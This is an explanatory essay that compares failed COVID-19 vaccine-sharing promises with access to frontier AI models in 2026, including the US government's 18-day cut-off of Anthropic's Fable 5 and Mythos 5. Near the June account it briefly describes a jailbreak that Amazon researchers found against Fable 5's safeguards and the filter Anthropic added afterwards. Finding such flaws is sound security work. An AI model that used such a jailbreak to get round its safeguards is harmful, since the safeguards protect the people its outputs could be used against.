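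Watson and colleagues estimate that every 10,000 doses averted 46 deaths in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones. These averages aren't evidence that rich countries made better use of vaccine, because the high-income figure includes the first doses, which went to older people. Sharing after that point would have moved doses from healthy young adults, who benefited much less from them.

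Infection gave many people some immunity before they were vaccinated. Late doses save so few lives in the epidemic models because the models include this immunity.

The models' most optimistic assumptions are about delivery. Moore and colleagues assume that 90 per cent of people over 60 in every country would accept a vaccine, and that health services could give it as soon as it arrived. Only 39 per cent of older adults in low-income countries had received a full course even after two years of surplus. If uptake had been the same in 2021, the benefit for that age group would have been less than half the model's estimate. That is probably too pessimistic, since demand for earlier doses would have been much stronger.

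The coverage targets were demanding in the same way. To reach 20 per cent by December 2021, low-income countries would have had to vaccinate three and a half times as many people as they did. To reach 40 per cent, they would have had to vaccinate nearly twelve times as many.

### Would sharing have cost lives in rich countries?

In Moore and colleagues' model, full vaccine sharing would have raised deaths in high-income countries by 22 per cent if people there had behaved exactly as they did. Their claim that distributing vaccine by need would benefit everyone therefore depends on people in rich countries behaving differently. Giving more weight to age when dividing the doses reduces the increase to 16 per cent, but also reduces the fall in deaths in low-income countries from 39 to 30 per cent. Applied to the 2.5 million excess deaths that Watson and colleagues estimate for high-income countries,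 these increases come to roughly 550,000 and 400,000 deaths. The 1.3 million figure is what remains after subtracting the added deaths in rich countries.

In the scenario where countries giving up vaccine lift their restrictions more slowly, the pandemic's toll falls from 133 to 84 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, which implies about 3.6 million lives saved instead of 1.3 million.

This larger figure is much less reliable. Moore and colleagues call the behavioural response highly speculative, and people in rich countries were already tired of restrictions. Much of the extra gain also comes from a rule in the model that makes the emergence of new variants depend on how many people have been infected so far. With few enough infections, Delta never appears. But the earliest known Delta samples date from October 2020, before public vaccination began, so sharing vaccines might have slowed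 Delta's spread but could not have prevented it from emerging.

Rich countries could have avoided most of the extra deaths by vaccinating their own over-65s before sharing doses. Sharing would still have led to some deaths among younger people, and governments would have had to defend that to their voters.

### The range that survives

The two direct estimates of how many deaths sharing the same doses more fairly in 2021 would have prevented are 670,000 and 1.3 million. Both depend on poorer countries being able to use the extra vaccine. If they had used only half of it in time, the lower estimate would fall to a little over 300,000. A higher death toll could raise the upper estimate above 2 million, but only if delivery had also gone nearly as well as Moore and colleagues assume.

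A reasonable range is therefore 300,000 to 1.3 million deaths, after subtracting the extra deaths that fairer sharing would have caused in rich countries. This range is a judgement based on a handful of studies, not a statistical interval. Without that subtraction, the number of people in poorer countries who died for lack of a fair share is higher, probably by at least 200,000.

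## What makes a sharing promise binding

In 2020, governments promised to share vaccines, and many broke or stretched that promise once keeping it meant making their own people wait. They may well have been sincere, but that spring there was no vaccine to share, so the promise required no sacrifice. A commitment is credible if whoever made it still has reason to keep it when it comes due, and most of the 2020 promises were not credible in this sense.

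### Four kinds of promise

| Form of promise | What happens if the promiser breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Others criticise it | The G7's pledge at Carbis Bay |
| Contract without penalties | The buyer waits, and may get some money back | South Africa's contract with Pfizer |
| Contract with penalties | The seller pays an agreed sum | AstraZeneca's settlement with the European Union |
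| Share set aside at the source | Somebody has to stop doses that are already on their way | WHO's influenza contracts |

A government can break a declaration just by delaying. When a share is set aside at the source, a fixed part of every batch goes to the recipient as it leaves the factory, so nobody has to decide each month whether to give. Recipients also get their first doses when everyone else does, while vaccine is still scarce. COVAX relied mostly on contracts without enforceable dates.

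### Leaving the pool

Suppose Eastland and Westland each have 10 million people, of whom 2 million are at high risk because they are old or ill. Each country has backed a different vaccine maker, and each maker has an independent 50% chance of success. A successful maker can supply enough vaccine for 4 million people before the epidemic peaks. Vaccination saves one life for every 100 high-risk people vaccinated and one for every 2,000 other people.

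Before the trials end, the two governments consider sharing equally whatever their makers produce. This is how many lives the vaccine would save in Eastland:

| Which maker succeeds | Chance | Eastland alone | Eastland in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Only Eastland's | 25% | 21,000 | 20,000 |
| Only Westland's | 25% | 0 | 20,000 |
| Neither | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 10,500 | 15,250 |

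Pooling saves 4,750 more lives in each country on average, so both governments sign. Then Eastland's vaccine works and Westland's fails. If Eastland stays, it vaccinates its 2 million people at high risk and saves 20,000 lives. If it leaves, it can also vaccinate 2 million healthier people and save another 1,000, but Westland loses the 20,000 lives that sharing would have saved there. Eastland no longer needs insurance against its own vaccine failing, so staying would only mean saving 1,000 fewer of its own people.

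If Eastland's government values a life at 2 million dollars, leaving is worth 2 billion dollars to it. To keep Eastland in, the penalty would have to be larger than that, which at two doses per person is more than 500 dollars for each dose it withholds. If Eastland expects a three-in-four chance of escaping the penalty, the penalty has to exceed 8 billion dollars. If keeping the vaccine would also let it gain 10 billion dollars by reopening its economy early, even a penalty it was sure to face would have to exceed 12 billion.

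Vaccinating Westlanders might also benefit Eastland through fewer imported infections, fewer new variants and more trade. On health grounds alone, Eastland stays if vaccinating 2 million Westlanders saves at least 1,000 lives in Eastland. That is unlikely, because a dose sent abroad would have to protect Eastlanders as well as the same dose given to a healthy Eastlander. But saving even 400 lives in Eastland would reduce the necessary penalty from 2 billion dollars to 1.2 billion.

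Penalties probably work much better on companies than on governments. The Brussels court threatened AstraZeneca with a penalty of 10 euros per missing dose. In the Richland and Poorland example, an extra 2.60 dollars per dose was enough to offset the company's gain from serving the richer customer first. Either sum would matter little to a government with frightened voters.

A large country can also insure itself by ordering from several makers, which leaves it little reason to join the pool at all.

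Setting Westland's share aside at the source would make it harder for Eastland to leave, though it would not reduce what Eastland gains by leaving. Eastland would have to stop the lorries at the border, and it could not recover the doses that had already crossed.

### Money or politics?

By one account, sharing failed mainly because COVAX lacked money and a good design. It had to raise funds and invent its rules while rich countries were signing contracts. *Improving global governance of pandemic response* calls for a lean and well-funded body with the power to coordinate buying and distribution for poorer countries. This account fits Agarwal and Reed's finding that late signing explains most of the delay in deliveries, since a fund with cash in May 2020 could have ordered alongside the first rich buyers.

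In the rival account, domestic politics matters most. The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and with voters, parties and industries at home. A deal lasts only if both the foreign governments and the domestic groups accept it.

In 2020, leaders promised solidarity with other countries while also promising their own citizens early access to vaccines. Britain promoted an international statement on equal access that contained no firm obligations, while its business secretary, Alok Sharma, announced that if the Oxford vaccine worked, "people in the UK will get the first access to it". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, helped launch the joint effort in April and later contacted company heads herself to secure doses for the EU. President Trump signed an order that put all Americans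 ahead of any sharing. On one view, any scheme that relies on solidarity will fail the same way, however much money it has.

Vaccine-producing countries could have been expected to put their own people first during COVID-19. During the swine flu outbreak, Medical Xpress (2009) reported that in past pandemics no producing country had exported vaccine before it had enough for its own people, and that contracts with foreign buyers might prove meaningless. Even the United States cut an order from the Australian company CSL from 36 million doses to 14 million, mainly because CSL had to serve Australia first, according to CIDRAP News' *US reduces order for CSL's H1N1 vaccine* (2010).

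The political account is stronger for the first half of 2021. By that summer the COVAX AMC had plenty of money but still had to wait for doses, and more money would not have released the vaccine that India was holding back. A richer COVAX could have signed contracts earlier, but rich governments could then have raised their offers. Money and design mattered more where governments weren't competing, as with vaccination campaigns, surplus doses and the reserve for refugees.

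But some sharing was politically possible, since France and India both gave doses away while many of their own people were waiting. Those gifts were small compared with what the two countries used at home, which suggests that voters will more readily tolerate sending a modest share abroad than putting every dose into a shared pool.

Some who stress politics conclude that countries should share knowledge instead of doses, so that each region can serve its own people first. The Independent Panel (2025), an expert group that WHO set up to review the response to COVID-19, also cites a breakdown of solidarity and urges regions to develop and make their own vaccines, tests and drugs. This approach requires countries to give up less than sharing doses does, but it is slow, and a country that makes vaccines can still withhold them from its neighbours. The world's largest vaccine maker was next door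 to Bangladesh and Nepal, in India, but it was of little use to them once India stopped exports.

### How much priority is fair?

Many ethicists accept that a government may favour its own people to some extent, because they pay for it, obey its laws and depend on it for protection. Kyle Ferguson and Arthur Caplan argued in 2020 that limited national partiality is part of justice. The opposing view is that where people are born is a matter of luck, so vaccine should go wherever it prevents the most harm.

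Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2021) proposed in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* that a government may keep vaccine for its residents until deaths fall to about the level of a bad influenza season, provided it also takes reasonable public health measures. After that it should let doses go abroad. Societies accept influenza deaths as a normal risk, so a government can't easily claim an emergency when COVID-19 causes no more deaths than a bad influenza season.

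Both sides can object to this limit. A government may want to keep extra doses in case a new variant arrives. Poorer countries can object that their people are still dying at crisis levels while a rich country brings its own deaths down to normal. But the limit would require a government to justify each dose it kept beyond that point, which few governments did in 2021.

Even a fairly strong preference for its own citizens would not justify Eastland leaving the pool, because its government would have to value one Eastlander's life more than 20 Westlanders' lives. Eastland also accepted Westland's promise while both were in danger, and would have taken half of Westland's vaccine if the trials had gone the other way. If it left after a lucky result, it would have had the pool's protection and then refused to give Westland the same protection.

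Another argument is that countries that supply virus samples or trial volunteers help create the vaccine, so they have a claim to some of it. This argument has influenced international agreements the most, because poor countries can withhold samples.

### The influenza contracts

WHO coordinates a network of laboratories that collects influenza viruses and passes samples to vaccine makers. In the 2000s Indonesia stopped sharing its samples of H5N1 bird flu, complaining that it got too little in return. WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires companies that want samples from the network to sign a contract with WHO.

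Under WHO's model contract, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine in real time, reserve that much at affordable prices, donate antiviral drugs, reserve antiviral drugs, license its technology to makers in developing countries with royalties, or license it to them without royalties. A footnote lets WHO negotiate the vaccine percentages between 5 and 20 per cent. Disputes go to binding arbitration.

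The first nine vaccine makers to sign used that flexibility. They promised to donate between 7.5 and 10 per cent of their output, and most reserved only another 2 or 2.5 per cent. None promised to transfer technology. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that more than 100 contracts have been signed and that they secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production.

That would be a large improvement on 2009. The world could make about 6.4 billion doses of pandemic influenza vaccine a year, according to a 2015 estimate. Eleven per cent of that is 700 million doses, nine times what WHO delivered during the swine flu pandemic. But there has been no influenza pandemic since, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver.

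Companies can also avoid the contracts. In the mid-2010s, half of the 18 vaccine makers that benefited from the network had not signed one. A company can now design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence without receiving a sample, as several did for COVID-19.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which would extend this approach beyond influenza. Developing countries had pressed for a fixed share of production. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that negotiators settled the question of a share before the last dispute, over technology transfer. The final text leaves such transfers to mutual agreement.

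According to the text published by WHO (2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract giving WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency. The 20 per cent is a target with some flexibility. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices.

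In 2021 such a share would have given WHO about 100 million doses by mid-March and at least 600 million by the end of June. By mid-October, COVAX had delivered little more than half that many.

Governments promised much less themselves. During a pandemic, each "shall consider" setting aside some of the vaccine it buys and "should avoid" unnecessarily large stockpiles. The official WHO text (2025) also requires each government to have a policy on attaching access conditions to public research money. Such conditions would be well timed, because companies would still want the money, but governments can choose how strict to make them.

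The agreement sets no penalty for a government that breaks it. A body that reviews compliance will make only non-binding recommendations, and a dispute can go to arbitration only if both sides consent in writing. A country can also withdraw, starting three years after it joins.

None of this is in force. Countries can't sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and it takes effect only after sixty countries ratify it. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex. Their draft from the end of April had 17 pages and 450 pairs of brackets, which mark unsettled wording, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization members ask for more time* (2026). The Assembly gave them another year, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published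 in November, gives May 2027 as the new target.

The main dispute is about when a company that uses a pathogen should become legally bound to give something in return. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two rival models. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of samples and raw data, and it wants users to accept binding duties early. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases and offer different kinds of access.

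More than 80 countries, mostly developing ones, proposed standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that blanket duties from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small firms and drive users away. Developing countries fear that an open route to the data would let companies opt out of sharing benefits.

Both sides have hardened their language. An EU negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned in September that ideological polarisation threatened the agreement, according to Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*. In November Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience", as Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reported. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully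 with PABS negotiations*, quotes a delegate from a developing country who refused any duty to share pathogens while rich countries objected to access contracts and early benefits. (Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which campaigns on the developing countries' side.)

The developing countries have good reason to want contracts first. A country that publishes a virus sequence has nothing left to bargain with when the vaccine arrives months later. Its threat to withhold the sequence is also not very credible, because a country with an outbreak needs a vaccine sooner than anyone, and once the virus crosses a border, another country can publish the sequence. Contracts that companies sign before a pandemic, as some have for influenza, avoid both problems.

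The United States took no part in the final agreement and left WHO in January 2026, which makes this harder. According to *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*, the 20 per cent rule covers companies in participating countries. American factories had made 27 per cent of the world's COVID-19 vaccine by mid-March 2021, so without them WHO's share under the rule would have been 73 million doses by then instead of 100 million. An American company might still sign voluntarily, or supply WHO from a plant in Europe.

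The United States is also making its own deals with some African countries. Medicines Law & Policy warns that these deals could provide access to pathogen data outside the WHO system. Companies with that access would have less reason to sign a contract with WHO.

### Would the reserve survive an export halt?

Under the present terms, a company whose government stopped its exports would probably owe WHO no compensation for the delay. The model influenza contract leaves open which events beyond a company's control excuse it from delivering, but the contracts that companies signed in the framework's early years include embargoes, requisitions and acts of government. WHO has sought assurances from governments that they would allow exports of the reserved vaccine, but these assurances are also only declarations.

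The Pandemic Agreement adds little, since its parties only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. A government could withhold permits for months and defend doing so under that wording. The annex is supposed to make exports easier, but negotiators have not settled how.

A reserve drawn from many manufacturers would at least withstand one country's export halt better than COVAX, which relied on the Serum Institute of India. India had made about 14 per cent of the world's vaccine by mid-March 2021, so its halt would have cut a worldwide reserve by about that much. If the United States and the European Union had also stopped exports, the reserve would have lost 60 per cent of its supply, and most of the remaining doses would have come from China.

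Bown (2023) proposes to bind governments themselves through an agreement among willing WTO members that would set enforceable limits on export restrictions and trigger coordinated subsidies for making vaccines and their ingredients. If members could withhold those subsidies and ingredients from a government that broke the rules, it would feel the effects within weeks, whereas a trade dispute can take years.

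Even that might not keep a large country to its promise during a terrible wave. A rule that let a government reduce the reserved share for a fixed number of weeks, but never below a stated minimum, would be easier to keep than a ban on all restrictions. With a minimum of 10 per cent, India would have had to allow the export of only about 6 million of Serum's doses in April 2021.

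## Access to frontier AI in 2026: the promises and the June cut-off

In June 2026 the United States government barred foreigners from using two of the world's most capable AI models, and lifted the ban 18 days later. As with India's vaccine halt, officials published no order and set no end date. Over the previous year, companies and governments, including the American government, had promised to spread AI widely.

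### A service that its owner can switch off

A trained AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish theirs, and once people have downloaded copies, neither the developer nor a government can take them back.

The leading American developers do not release the weights of their strongest models. Users reach the models over the internet, through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program use another). Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that such a model typically stays on servers in the United States even when people abroad use it. A foreign hospital or bank that relies on one therefore has no copy to run if the service stops.

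Three parties can restrict access to a frontier AI model. The developer can switch the model off, limit how much each customer uses or turn a customer away. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other developers' models through their cloud services, so they control access for customers who use those services. The American government can forbid the developer to serve particular customers.

Developers also restrict access for their own reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a model called Mythos Preview. It gave access to only about 50 selected partners, because the model could outdo human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

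### The promises, from weakest to firmest

In February 2026, governments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopted a declaration recognising "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that the United States, China, the European Union and Britain all adopted it. Recognising that access is important doesn't oblige anyone to provide it, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the contents as voluntary principles. "AI resources" could also mean data or computing power rather than the best American models. The signatories only took note of a separate Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, according to India's state broadcaster, News On AIR (2026).

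The companies were more specific. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that "we intend to expand our geographical reach much further", and that it was working to release a model as capable as Mythos to the public once it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI wrote "We believe in broad access" in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and planned a general release "in the coming weeks". These are stated intentions, which the companies can revise whenever they like.

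American export policy was firmer in one respect, because a presidential order binds officials. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American* (July 2025) commits the government to "supporting the global deployment of United States-origin AI technologies". It also directs the Commerce Department to set up a programme for selling allies complete packages of chips, software and models. One aim of the AI Action Plan, published the same month, was to "ensure our allies are building on American technology", as quoted in *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

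But the order left the government free to refuse exports. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the packages must comply with export controls. In its call for proposals, quoted by CyberScoop, the Department of Commerce said only that a package "may receive" priority when officials review export licences. The department accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June (Department of Commerce, 2026), so it was still inviting companies to export American AI during the 18 days when it barred foreigners from two of the best American models.

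Agreements with particular institutions were probably the firmest promises. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the European Union negotiated one with Anthropic in early June that gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5. Such an agreement can bind Anthropic, but the American government can still forbid Anthropic to honour it.

### Ten days in June

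On 2 June Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The new partners included organisations in Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Many ran power, water or health services, or maintained software those services depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so some may not have got it before the cut-off.

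President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) sets out a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help the government choose those partners. Nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. Because the department used an older export law, the requirement didn't violate the order's wording, but the order had given companies little reason to expect it.

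Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of vetted partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5.21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that "until further notice" the company needed an individual licence to provide the models to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

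Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, including Americans. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its older models stayed available.

Suppose an American bank has built Fable 5 into software that 5,000 employees use, 200 of whom are foreign nationals. All their requests would reach Anthropic through the bank's single account, so Anthropic couldn't tell which came from the 200. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies to look for such indirect connections, including automated tools that call a model without anyone logging in.

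Reddie remarks in passing that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since it cut off American customers too. But when the government later restored access for selected institutions, it also exempted their foreign employees, which suggests that sorting users by nationality was impractical.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Officials had told the company about a jailbreak only verbally. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak consisted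 of little more than giving Fable 5 a particular codebase and asking it to fix the flaws.

Anthropic called the shutdown a misunderstanding and said that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify withdrawing a product. It later gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could still have used other models to do everything described in Amazon's report.

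The government answered mainly at a congressional hearing in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

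The jailbreak also doesn't explain the ban on Mythos 5 well, because vetted users already had a version with fewer safeguards. Another reported worry fits better. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says American officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would be a reason to exclude one partner, but it can't explain a ban on Canadians.

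Some observers suspected the ban was revenge. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that others thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The administration complained that the company had not taken the jailbreak seriously. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government soon restricted OpenAI's new model as well, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

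The legal basis was doubtful too. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. The clause it used against Anthropic concerns military intelligence in particular countries. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), nobody had previously used such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

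### Was it a "kill switch"?

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that Canada would be at fault if it didn't "build out and diversify". He was already trying to diversify Canada's trade, and aimed to double exports to countries other than the United States within a decade (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

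Europeans were angrier. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, called the episode a "kill switch", a term Europeans had long used for America's supposed power to disable technology they depend on. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* also treats the episode as that threat come true.

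The law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees, arguing that the incident should not be read as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since the order made no distinction between allies and adversaries and Americans lost access to the models too. But Europe was dependent whatever the motive, and ENISA would have lost access to Mythos 5 whether the US government was targeting the EU, China or Anthropic.

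Security experts objected that the ban hurt defenders. More than 80 of them, including senior staff at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter against it by 14 June.

### Access returns in stages

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of vetted partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 listed American institutions |
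| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | American institutions, with other partners still waiting |

On 26 June Lutnick waived the licence for Mythos 5 for the listed institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The French government still had no access to Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at a listed American company could use it again.

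The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners (20, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack) whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from "global partners who need them", among others. Winter-Levy (2026) writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that the government barred the release. In practice, the request may have differed little from a ban, since Anthropic's public model was still switched off and OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order.

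The department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

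The legal ban lasted 18 days, but some foreigners waited longer for access. When it ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos 5. But Fable 5 had been available to the public for only three days before the shutdown, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. A ban on a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage.

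### From July to December

The government does not appear to have issued a standing rule on which foreigners may use American models. In July, Kessler said he expected more rules and called the voluntary arrangement in the June order the current framework. He also said that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow it. That makes the arrangement less voluntary than the order suggests. Letters like the one to Anthropic don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, so one official can cut off access quickly.

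The main new regulation covers computing power but doesn't regulate who may use a finished model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts American-owned companies.

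The November rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which extended export controls to model weights but was never enforced. The published rules on models are therefore looser than before, but this gives foreign users little security, because the department needed no published rule to cut them off in June.

Allies have mostly made plans. In early June, before the cut-off, the European Union launched a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A European Commission action plan in July aims to create "structured mechanisms for secure access to advanced AI systems". At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition with binding safety rules and agreed access to advanced models. After the summit, the German Marshall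 Fund found that the allies still had no shared framework for controlling critical technology, and proposed a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI exports.

Building an independent supply would take Europe years. Chinese models are a quicker alternative, and the German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best of them can do most of what Fable 5 does. Winter-Levy advises middle-sized countries to seek leverage instead, by controlling some part of the AI supply chain that the United States needs. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea already have some, because American AI companies depend on their chips and chip-making equipment. Most signatories of the New Delhi declaration have no comparable leverage.

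## Where the vaccine comparison holds and fails for frontier AI

Countries without leverage have to rely on promises, and the vaccine record gives them good reason to worry. Here is the worry as an argument:

1. Promises to share vaccine gave way when doses were scarce and people at home wanted them.
2. Access to the best AI models will be scarce, and people at home will want it, in much the same way.
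3. The companies and governments that control the models will face the same pressure to put their own country first.
4. Therefore promises to share access to frontier AI will give way too.

The argument has some merit, but each of its premises is overstated, and sharing AI can be dangerous in a way that sharing COVID-19 vaccines was not.

### How well the premises hold up

The vaccine promises were partly kept. The G7 roughly met its written Carbis Bay commitment, and COVAX supplied most of the vaccine that low-income countries received in 2021. The main failure was that donor countries sent doses late, because sending them earlier would have made some of their own people wait. This evidence comes from only two pandemics.

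The premise holds in a narrower form: most promises gave way when keeping them meant that people at home had to wait. A defender of such promises could add that 2021 was an unusually bad time for cooperation. *Legal Paradigms and the Politics of Global COVID-19 Vaccine Access* calls hoarding by rich countries entirely predictable in a period of "rising populism, growing international rivalries, and a retreat from multilateralism". But those conditions have hardly improved since, and the United States has left WHO.

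People who doubt that AI will be scarce point out that it is software. The fullest study of how to share it is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025). They define "benefit sharing" as efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's benefits. They concede that such efforts may prove redundant, because people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models was falling.

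In *Cut Off*, Leicht replies in effect that cheap AI is not the same as the best AI. Every answer from a model takes computing power, and leading developers repeatedly run short of it. Better software makes a given level of ability cheaper each year, but the newest models have become more expensive to run.

Suppose a developer has enough computing power to answer 100 million requests a day with its newest model. Customers at home want 80 million and customers abroad want 60 million. If the developer serves its own country first, customers abroad get 20 million, a third of what they want. A year later, better software lets the same chips answer a billion requests a day at that level of quality, enough for everyone who wants the old model. But by then the developer has a better model, and the chips can answer only 100 million requests a day with it, so customers abroad again get a third of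 what they want from the newest model.

Demand for AI also doesn't fall once people have been served, as demand for vaccines does. An American who has had two doses leaves the queue, so even a country that vaccinates its own people first eventually has doses to spare. A satisfied AI customer comes back the next day with more work. If a provider can handle 100 million requests a day and demand at home rises from 80 million to 100 million, foreigners get nothing, and they can't expect a surplus later.

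Commercial interest seems to push against a home-first policy. American developers want foreign customers, and their government wants the world to build on American models instead of Chinese ones. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in 2025 that America had to win a race for adoption as well as one for innovation (Munga, 2026, *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*).

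But the Serum Institute had strong commercial reasons to keep exporting too, and India's government still stopped it. International partnerships gave little protection either. *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine Access* describes how scientists' cross-border vaccine projects turned into "national" assets. Leicht adds that foreign demand matters less in AI than in ordinary software, because each new customer uses scarce computing power. He thinks the US government might one day give American firms priority access to what American models can produce.

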